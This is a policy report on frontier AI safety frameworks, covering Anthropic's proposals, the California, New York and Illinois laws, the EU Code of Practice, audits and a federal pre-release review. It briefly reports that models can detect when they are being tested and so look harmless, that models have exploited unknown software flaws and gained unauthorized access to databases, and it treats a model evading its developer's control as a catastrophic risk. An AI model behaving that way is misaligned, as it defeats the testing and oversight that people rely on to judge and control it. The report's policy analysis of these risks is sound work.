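# Secure Development Frameworks for frontier AI: minimum contents, whistleblower protection, record-keeping and revision

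## What a Secure Development Framework is and what it must contain

A Secure Development Framework (SDF) is a document in which the developer of a very capable AI model sets out how it will test the model for catastrophic dangers and what it will do about any it finds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the name in July 2025 when it proposed that the law should require the largest developers to write, follow and publish such a document. No statute uses the name, but California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require a similar document called a "frontier AI framework", and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar "Safety and Security Framework". The SDF is unrelated to the Secure Software Development Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gives guidance on writing software with fewer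 security holes.

### Frontier models, and why a developer would commit itself in advance

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Lawmakers need something they can measure, and the three states chose the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The act defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model once its training has used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would take a single chip performing 10^15 operations a second about 3,200 years. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer that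 keeps training an older model has to keep adding the new computation.

Computation is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody knows how dangerous the result will be. California seems to expect its computation threshold to become outdated. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the threshold, taking into account whether developers can tell early on that they are covered and whether outsiders can check this.

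A Secure Development Framework deals with rare but very large dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the control of the people running it. Legislators and companies call these catastrophic risks, though their definitions differ in ways that matter later in this report. Ordinary complaints about AI, such as wrong or biased answers, mostly fall outside these definitions.

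Developers already test for such dangers before a release, and many publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and summarises its testing and safeguards. A framework comes before the system card and sets the rules the developer will use to judge all its models.

The order matters because a test result by itself does little to settle whether a model is too dangerous to release. Suppose a model helps testers with no laboratory training through seven of ten steps towards a pathogen. A company that decides what is acceptable only after seeing the score, with the money spent and a launch date near, can find reasons to accept almost any result. If it had written down beforehand that seven steps trigger stricter safeguards, it would have to apply them or visibly break its word. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follows this pattern. OpenAI will not deploy a model with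 "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model with "Critical" capability must have safeguards in place during development, whatever the plans for release. Vague wording weakens such commitments, and terms like "sufficiently" leave a good deal of room for interpretation.

### From company policies to a proposed law

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the texts clause by clause.

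The policies are most alike in the commitments that are easiest to make. All twelve describe safeguards on deployed models, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the developer must add protections. Eight state conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, which is worrying because a test that doesn't do this can make a dangerous model look safe. METR also found that the companies do not all focus on the same dangers. Cohere's policy, for instance, deals more with malware and discriminatory outputs than with catastrophe.

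*The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, an essay Anthropic published on 7 July 2025, likens the SDF to the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy and to the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. These policies were voluntary, and Anthropic argued that a legal duty would stop developers from withdrawing their disclosures as their models grew more powerful. It intended the proposal for federal, state or international use. Because the law would require what Anthropic already did, it would add little to the company's own burden. The details therefore deserve a close reading, although this doesn't make the idea wrong.

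### The seven minimum standards

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, whose details fill two pages, requires covered companies to develop and follow a Secure Development Framework (SDF) before deployment. The SDF must meet seven minimum standards. Each is stated in a line or two, mostly without reasons, so readers have to infer the purpose of several from the wording.

1. The SDF identifies the model or models to which it applies. A developer may have many models in use and in training at once. Without a list, a company that had skipped a test could reply that its promise concerned some other model.

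2. It describes how the company plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, "including standards, capability evaluations, and mitigations". This assessment plan is the core of the document. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do when someone tries hard to get a dangerous result out of it. Mitigations can be anything from training the model to refuse certain requests to restricting who may use it. Anthropic left the choice of tests, pass marks and safeguards to the company.

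3. It addresses the process for modifying the SDF. Anthropic argued in its essay that evaluation methods become outdated within months, and a framework that could never change would soon prescribe useless tests. A stated procedure also gives outsiders something to hold a revision against. The standard is silent on what the procedure should be: a company could satisfy it by writing that its chief executive may amend the document at will.

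4. It identifies one corporate officer with primary responsibility for compliance and implementation. In a large company a duty that belongs to everyone is easy to lose between the research, security and product teams. A named officer gives employees and regulators somebody to ask, and gives that officer a personal reason to ask questions internally.

5. It describes the whistleblower processes through which employees can raise concerns, and their protections from retaliation. Nearly all the evidence about whether a company follows its own framework lies inside the company, so employees are the likeliest people to notice a skipped test or a softened result. The standard covers concerns about the SDF's content as well as its implementation. An employee who thinks the plan too weak should therefore have a channel, even if the company is following it to the letter.

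6. It requires the company to confirm separately, before it deploys a frontier model, that it has implemented the SDF and the policies that go with it. A company can write a good plan and never carry it out. The confirmation puts a checkpoint between the two, at the last moment when delay still keeps the model out of the public's hands. Anthropic did not specify who should receive it.

7. The company retains copies of its SDFs and their updates for at least five years. Companies tend to overwrite a policy page when they revise it. With the old copies, an investigator looking into an accident can establish which promises applied on the day the model came out. The standard mentions the frameworks and the updates, and leaves out the test results behind them.

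The list covers less substance than the voluntary policies but more procedure. It does not mention capability thresholds, conditions for halting development or deployment, or security for model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), although eleven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had made commitments on weight security. It does include a named officer, a whistleblower channel and a five-year archive, none of which has its own heading among the nine common elements that METR identified. Anthropic was proposing minimum requirements, and an outsider can check most of them without judging the quality of the science.

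Some of this became law, but none of the three state laws requires a framework to name a responsible officer. The closest equivalent in New York and Illinois is a separate filing in which the developer names people who will answer the state's inquiries, a lighter role than being responsible for compliance.

### Publication, certification and redaction

The proposal requires public disclosure because an SDF kept private would not discipline anyone. The company must post its current SDF on its public website. When it deploys a new model or adds a substantial new capability to an existing one, it must publish a system card with a summary of the tests, results and mitigations that the SDF required. It must also publicly certify that it is complying.

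The company's certificate is a public statement that someone can show to be false, and a second provision would give it legal weight. Anthropic wanted the law to prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, with civil penalties for material violations. Anthropic presented this as a protection for whistleblowers. Existing protections cover reports of lawbreaking, so if a company may lawfully misdescribe its safety testing, an employee who reveals the lie has not exposed a violation and may not be protected. If the false statement is itself illegal, the existing protections can apply.

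Under Anthropic's draft, companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information, and information that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. They would have to identify and briefly justify each omission in the public version. California's SB 53 has a similar rule, but it allows redactions to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. SB 53 is stricter on this point because it leaves out "confidential business information". That is the loosest of Anthropic's categories, since much of what a company would rather not disclose is not a trade secret.

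California requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report, its counterpart to the system card, before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law, so companies that already published good system cards had little to add.

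### Which companies and which risks

Anthropic wanted to cover only the largest developers and to spare start-ups. It suggested combining thresholds for computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, revenue, and research and development, but the proposal itself gives no figures. The essay gives two examples that the company had discussed internally: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research and capital spending of around $1 billion a year.

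The states chose a simpler test. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and only large frontier developers have to write a framework. Because the test uses revenue, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales could train a frontier model without having to write a framework, which the alternative test might have avoided. It would still have to produce the basic transparency report and report serious incidents.

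The definitions of catastrophic risk differ more. Anthropic named two sources of harm. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The other is a model that does "significant harm" by acting on its own against what its developers and users wanted. The proposal doesn't quantify "significant", and it requires companies to deal only with "unreasonable" risks.

California's legislature replaced those adjectives with numbers. A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a listed kind:

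- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

If a criminal instructs an AI agent to break into a hospital network and then leaves it to work alone, the agent is doing what its user intended, so Anthropic's definition probably does not cover the case. SB 53 does cover it if the damage is large enough, because its definition depends on the absence of human supervision, regardless of the user's intention. But a criminal who directs each step, with the model as an adviser, seems to fall outside both definitions, however great the damage.

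SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm done in combination with other software where the model did not materially contribute. The single-incident rule probably excludes more in practice. If a model enabled a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion but would not meet the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

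### The laws that followed

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after Anthropic's proposal. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with text that follows California's definitions almost word for word. Illinois's governor signed a third law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out its yearly independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two laws.

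All three legislatures built on what companies were already doing. California's legislature stated in its findings that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, concludes that, in general, modest bills that mirror industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed to gain support. In a further framework from June 2026, Anthropic asked for more than it had in 2025.

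The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for dangers specific to the most advanced models. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI for the safety chapter alone. Meta declined to sign and has to satisfy the AI Act by other means.

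The lower threshold may catch more companies than the drafters expected. Samwald, Ziosi, Zacherl and colleagues (2025), who chaired the work on the safety chapter, wrote in the *Code of Practice* that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations. They warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

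A signatory to the European Code gives its Safety and Security Framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, and must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. An American company publishes its framework on its website. The two frameworks cover some of the same risks, but the Code adds harmful manipulation, and its cyber offence category does not require the model to act alone.

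In Europe and Illinois the duties arrive in stages. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported, a year after the duties themselves began. In Illinois a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file from the start of 2027 but needs no framework under that law until 2028. METR keeps a comparison of the four regimes, which it updated on 28 July 2026, and the essentials are these:

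| Law | Name of the document | Who has to write one | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier AI framework | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier AI framework | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier AI framework | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
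| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Safety and Security Framework | Signatories of the safety chapter whose models carry systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 |

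## The case for mandatory disclosure with the content left to developers

Anthropic's proposal and the three state laws all specify the subjects that a framework must cover and leave the methods to the developer.

California adopted this arrangement after a more demanding bill failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*. He asked a group of scholars for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025, three weeks before Anthropic published its proposal. The scholars backed no particular bill, but the legislature copied some of their sentences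 into the findings at the start of SB 53.

The act lists ten subjects, and a large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" each of them. Six follow the life of a model: how the company defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews those tests and safeguards before deploying the model or using it extensively in-house, how it secures the weights, how it manages risks from its own internal use, and how it responds to serious incidents. The other four are the use of outside assessors, the use of national and international standards, internal governance, and revision of the framework itself. The word "approaches" is permissive, so a developer that wrote that it uses no outside assessors, and gave its reasons, would arguably have covered that subject. The developer must still comply with whatever it has written.

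### Tests that date within months

Anthropic wants to keep tests out of the statute mainly because they go out of date faster than legislatures can act. The history of SB 53 supports this. Its author introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, almost nine months later. In February, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, OpenAI rated its models a "Medium" risk for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In April it warned that they were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A test that legislators chose in January to separate safe models from dangerous ones might have been useless by the time Newsom signed the bill.

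The science of testing was also immature. Bommasani and colleagues called current techniques "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do anyway. They also reported new evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. If a test were fixed in law, every developer would know it in advance and could train towards it.

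Detailed rules can work in other fields. Bommasani and colleagues point out that building codes limit the height of a stair to 7.5 inches, and builders still put up houses every day. But those codes rest on long trial and error, which AI testing has had very little of. If that difference is the reason to leave the tests to developers, the case for doing so should weaken as the tests improve. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it wrote that standards should "begin as flexible, lightweight requirements" and adapt as a consensus forms.

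This argument shows that a legislature should not write the tests, but not that developers should, since an agency could revise them much faster than a legislature can. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes something similar, with agencies starting formal standard-setting and holding companies to the result. California considered a weaker form of the idea in an earlier version of SB 53, which gave the attorney general power to make rules. The final text replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the legislature. The case for choosing developers over an agency therefore needs a second premise about who knows enough to write the tests.

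### Who knows enough to write the tests

Most of the expertise is inside the companies. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier laboratories "possess the most holistic information" about their models' capabilities and risks. An agency that wanted to write tests for bioweapon assistance would have to learn much from the companies it was regulating, and its rule might be out of date by the time it was published. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on how to carry out SB 53, describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims.

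Developers' superior knowledge is also a reason for suspicion, and the California Report describes two industries that abused theirs. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty, then lobbied successfully for a single mild warning on cigarette packets. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both cases outside scientists had reached similar findings, but the companies withheld their own evidence and cast doubt on the rest. The report says that AI companies need not share those motives, but concludes that disclosure is necessary and not enough without independent checks.

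The legislature adopted only part of that conclusion. The California Report names three "key instruments" for transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information sharing. The matching finding in SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, uses the same wording but omits "third-party evaluations". The omission fits the bill's history. CSIS notes that in July 2025 legislators added a duty to retain an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. Citing the California Report in favour of disclosure alone therefore leaves out part of what it recommended.

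### The objection that the companies wrote the rules

If developers supply both the expertise and the content, the law may suit them. Noah (2026) argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in The New Republic, that President Trump is foolish to say AI needs no regulation, but that nobody should leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Wheeler (2026) makes a related argument in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution.

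There is evidence for their view. When CSIS compared nine frameworks, bills and proposals, it found Anthropic's among the lightest and called its lack of security measures surprising. It also found that state bills tended to lose their most contested provisions before they passed, probably in part because industry opposed them. Companies are still trying to shape a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) records that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a national law on 2 June 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

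But the companies did not write SB 53 on their own, and many of them did not want it. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill names its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, all advocacy groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology companies, joined a coalition letter against it. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) objects even to the rule that a company must justify what it redacts. The act also covers several things that Anthropic's proposal left out, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the reporting of serious incidents.

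This is a better reply to the charge about who drafted the statute than to the worry behind it, because each company still writes its own thresholds and can raise any it finds inconvenient.

The endorsements of this approach also come from overlapping groups of people. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California Report and the Carnegie report. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first, helped write the second and now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has moved to OpenAI. Another of its writers, Michael Chen, has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. The Carnegie report discloses all three moves and says that each person finished their work on it before moving, so the moves are weak evidence of bias. But the overlap does mean that the California Report, the legislature's findings and the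 Carnegie report are closer to one endorsement than three.

Mandatory disclosure also has support from elsewhere on the political spectrum. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

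### Publication as evidence for later rules

Mandatory disclosure may be a first step toward further regulation. Bommasani and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term they borrow from an international scientific report on AI safety. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose ineffective or unnecessary rules. If it waits for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late for prevention. Requiring companies to publish what they know is a modest way to act early, and it produces the evidence that legislators lack. Anthropic made the same argument in 2025, saying that people disagree about whether and when models could cause a catastrophe, and that published frameworks and system cards would help policymakers decide whether to go further. *Radical Optionality*, a set of recommendations to governments, also treats reporting rules as a way to build the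 capacity to regulate without creating large barriers to innovation.

Disclosure should cost companies little, since they already produce much of this information for their own use. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed, and they averaged only 31 percent for risk mitigations and 15 percent for the effects of their models after release. Bommasani and colleagues also expect competition to help, because a company that falls behind its rivals is easy to spot once safety practices are public and verified.

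Some scholars call this hope "transparency washing" because, they argue, disclosure absorbs effort that could have gone into changing how companies behave. Bommasani and colleagues reply that public documents let journalists, researchers and officials apply pressure together, and that governments should have a concrete plan for analysing and acting on what companies disclose.

California has the first of these but little of the second. From 2027, SB 53 requires yearly reports on safety incidents, whistleblower reports and whether the act's definitions need updating. None of these reports has to assess how good the frameworks are. That assessment is left to outsiders such as METR, and the legislature would have to pass another statute to act on their findings.

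The argument also gets weaker as evidence accumulates. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that models had now been documented finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorized access to external databases, risks that had previously been hypothetical. They still call SB 53 a critical first step, but write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want better evaluation, fuller incident reports to government and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI. California's legislators had allowed for this in their findings, writing that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care", a duty that SB 53 does not itself impose.

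### Why a law and not a promise

Published evidence is of limited use if the companies with the worst records can withhold theirs. Companies that publish voluntarily can also stop, as Anthropic warned, and they are most tempted to do so when a test has gone badly.

CSIS gives the related example of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Mythos model to a limited set of vetted organisations because it was good at finding security flaws. No authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have released the model. SB 53 would not have compelled the restriction either. But if a large developer had promised in its published framework to withhold such a model, releasing it anyway would break the law, at least until the developer changed the framework.

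Disclosure may also be easier to defend in court than most other duties. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and Bommasani and colleagues note that judges are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the rule is not unduly burdensome. A company's description of its own testing procedure probably comes closer to that standard than a judgment about how dangerous its product is.

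Some critics think even this requirement goes too far or falls on the wrong people. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, that governments can feasibly regulate domestic uses of AI, but that structural constraints weaken the usual tools for regulating development at the global frontier. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. That is a good argument for having both kinds of rule. A bank regulator can supervise a bank's chatbot, but a private individual who gets a model's help with a pathogen belongs to no regulated sector, and the developer may be the only party that could have foreseen the danger.

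CCIA also objects that SB 53 wrongly singles out large developers, since small ones can build risky models too. The legislature conceded the point in its findings and said that further legislation might be needed. But the objection is an odd reason to have no law, since the natural remedy would be to cover more companies.

### The fight over state laws

A larger group of critics accepts some regulation but wants it to be federal. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. CSIS reports that the order created a task force to challenge these laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the order's reasoning is that a patchwork of 50 regimes would thwart innovation and make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. An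 executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned. In March the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national law that would preempt (override) the state laws.

The patchwork argument fits AI legislation in general better than it fits these three acts. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, which opposes the state laws, describes several distinct patchworks, on matters as different as algorithmic pricing and the labelling of AI-generated content. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions, and none of them requires a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue to write a framework. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that many developers will meet the strictest common standard everywhere, so that three states would in effect set national policy. Opponents could fairly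 object to that on democratic grounds, but that is a different objection from the claim that developers would face 50 separate regimes.

If the federal government adopts incident-reporting requirements at least as strict as those in SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate them, and developers can then comply with SB 53's reporting rules by following the federal ones. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rules also violates California law. SB 53 has no equivalent option for frameworks.

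Congress has resisted broad preemption so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, says in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* that the idea "keeps coming back."

The proposal to preempt state AI laws returned in a narrower form in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would bar states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. It would leave in place laws of general application and laws on how companies offer or use AI after deployment. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that the clause would affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most.

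The draft would still impose a federal duty on developers to publish a framework, on nearly the same terms as the state laws, and would add independent verification. It is weaker than the state laws on some points, giving developers 15 days to report a serious incident, where New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and not requiring them to offer employees an anonymous internal channel. It goes further on others, because harm would no longer have to arise from a single incident to count as catastrophic, and the Secretary of Commerce could make rules. If Congress passed the draft in 2027, the freeze would last into 2030, and the framework and audit duties that Illinois has scheduled for 2028 could not begin on time.

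Supporters of mandatory disclosure have no reason to oppose a national law if the federal duty is at least as strong as the state duties it displaces. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would allow preemption only where the federal framework meets a list of minimum conditions, and would keep it narrow even then. The tobacco case supports that caution, since Bommasani and colleagues found that weaker federal regulation had preempted more assertive state efforts. The argument from evidence also counts against a three-year freeze, because no state could try a different rule during that time and let the others see how it worked.

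Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft had still not been formally introduced or enacted in December 2026. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the incoming Congress to want heavier regulation but to need a bill that can survive a presidential veto. He sees this as an opening for a light national law.

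### The unpublished federal review

The federal government has meanwhile built a voluntary alternative. After Mythos reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems, the White House briefly considered requiring government review of models before release. Trump instead signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The framework was due in early August. Semafor reported that the White House says it has discussed one with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish the details.

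Semafor's columnist partly defends the secrecy, arguing that most knowledge of AI safety is in the private sector and that the review mainly gives the government a head start on cyber capabilities that it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agrees that pre-release review is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified, but she objects to hiding everything else. Under export controls, the government has long published the performance figures that bring a product under review while keeping its own assessment methods secret. She sees no reason why it could not likewise tell AI developers what triggers a review, how long it can last and how to contest the result.

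On 12 June 2026, the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. De Mooy says this shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Anthropic said it had worked with officials on testing and had received assurances that the model was safe. Cato calls the system a licensing regime in disguise. The Federation of American Scientists has nearly the opposite worry, that no enforceable penalty stops a company from ignoring the voluntary framework. Both criticisms may be correct, since a developer can lawfully decline the review but the government has shown that it can create serious difficulties for a developer by other means.

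The review is not an adequate substitute for mandatory disclosure, mainly because it cannot supply the evidence needed for later rules. Federal officials may learn from it, but state legislators, independent researchers and the public learn almost nothing. Its one advantage over any published framework is that government testers can examine the model itself before release, while everyone else has to rely on the developer's account of it.

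## The case for outside audits and government power over release

In June 2026, eleven months after it proposed the Secure Development Framework, Anthropic wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient" and that governments should have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Its main reason was that models had become more capable, and it gave the software vulnerabilities that Mythos had found as an example.

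That shows the danger has grown, but it doesn't show why disclosure would fail to contain it. The better argument is that a published framework leaves a lot to the developer, which decides what counts as dangerous, runs the tests, describes the results and chooses whether to release the model. Outsiders can read everything the developer publishes and still not know whether it described the results accurately. If they think a threshold is too lenient, the law still allows it. Even a developer that honestly reports a serious danger may release the model if its own framework permits that.

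The company's incentives make this worse, because delay costs it revenue while people outside it would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Even conscientious staff are poorly placed to assess their own work when their employer could gain or lose billions of dollars on the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

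### What Anthropic added and what it dropped

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) keeps the idea of a published safety framework but adds other duties.

| | July 2025 proposal | June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The largest developers, with no fixed figures | Developers of models above 10^25 operations with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
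| Risks | CBRN weapons; harmful autonomous behaviour | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research and development |
| Regular reports | A system card at each major release | System cards, and a risk report at least every six months |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review |
| Certification | A public statement, and a confirmation before each deployment | A yearly certification to a government agency |
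| Whistleblowers | The framework describes the company's processes and protections | A separate legal duty, in the part on enforcement |
| Keeping old versions | At least five years | No term |
| Power over release | None | Several options for blocking or deterring deployment |

The spending test would close the gap that the states' revenue test leaves. The list of risks now includes cyberattacks and automated research but no longer includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

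The risk reports are probably the most useful addition to what companies publish. A system card describes one model around its launch, and the danger can change afterwards, such as when users get around a safeguard or staff start using a more powerful model internally. A risk report would cover every model the company offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses itself. Anthropic also proposes a demanding test for redactions: someone who reads only the public version should reach about the same conclusion on the level of risk as someone with all the company's information.

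The change to certification is a mixed improvement. A certificate filed with an agency is easier to act on than a statement on a website, and Anthropic wants civil penalties for material misrepresentation. But the company would file it only once a year and would no longer have to give the confirmation that the 2025 proposal required just before a deployment.

The framework's required contents have shrunk from seven items to four: the models it applies to, how the company evaluates each risk, the officer accountable for it, and the process for modifying it. Whistleblower processes moved to the enforcement part, where the requirements are stronger. A company could have met the 2025 standard by describing whatever channel it had, but the new text requires an anonymous channel, extends it to contractors and prohibits retaliation. The new text does not replace the five-year archive, and no developer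 obligation includes a retention period.

As in 2025, Anthropic was mostly asking the law to require what the company already did or planned to do. By July 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had sections on risk reports and external review. The company still wants a say in who examines its models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), the company declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The June framework would have allowed this, because it requires only one qualified evaluator, which the developer picks by default.

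### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor for a yearly audit. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. Levi and colleagues explain that the auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the law also has rules on screening for conflicts of interest.

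The auditor then compares what the company did with what the law's section on frameworks requires. Because a developer must follow the framework it publishes, the auditor looks for evidence that staff kept the company's promises. The auditor also assesses internal controls, the routines meant to catch broken promises. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the audit ends with a report that describes whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. The law has rules for publishing the report, and the audit is repeated every year.

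In the earlier example, the framework requires stricter safeguards once a model can complete seven of the ten steps towards a pathogen. A new model completes six, and the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. An auditor can establish that staff ran the test, recorded the score correctly and showed it to the right committee. The company has then complied with its framework, even if six steps was already far too many. If the company had set the threshold at nine, it could have released a more dangerous model with ordinary safeguards and still passed the audit.

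Financial auditors also check compliance, but against accounting rules that the audited company didn't write, whereas in Illinois the developer writes most of the rules. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards". *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from another law firm, Crowell & Moring, describes them as "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds broader. The statute's wording, which DLA Piper quotes as an "independent audit of compliance", favours the narrower reading. An auditor will have to look at the risk assessments to confirm that the company did them, but apparently needn't judge their quality.

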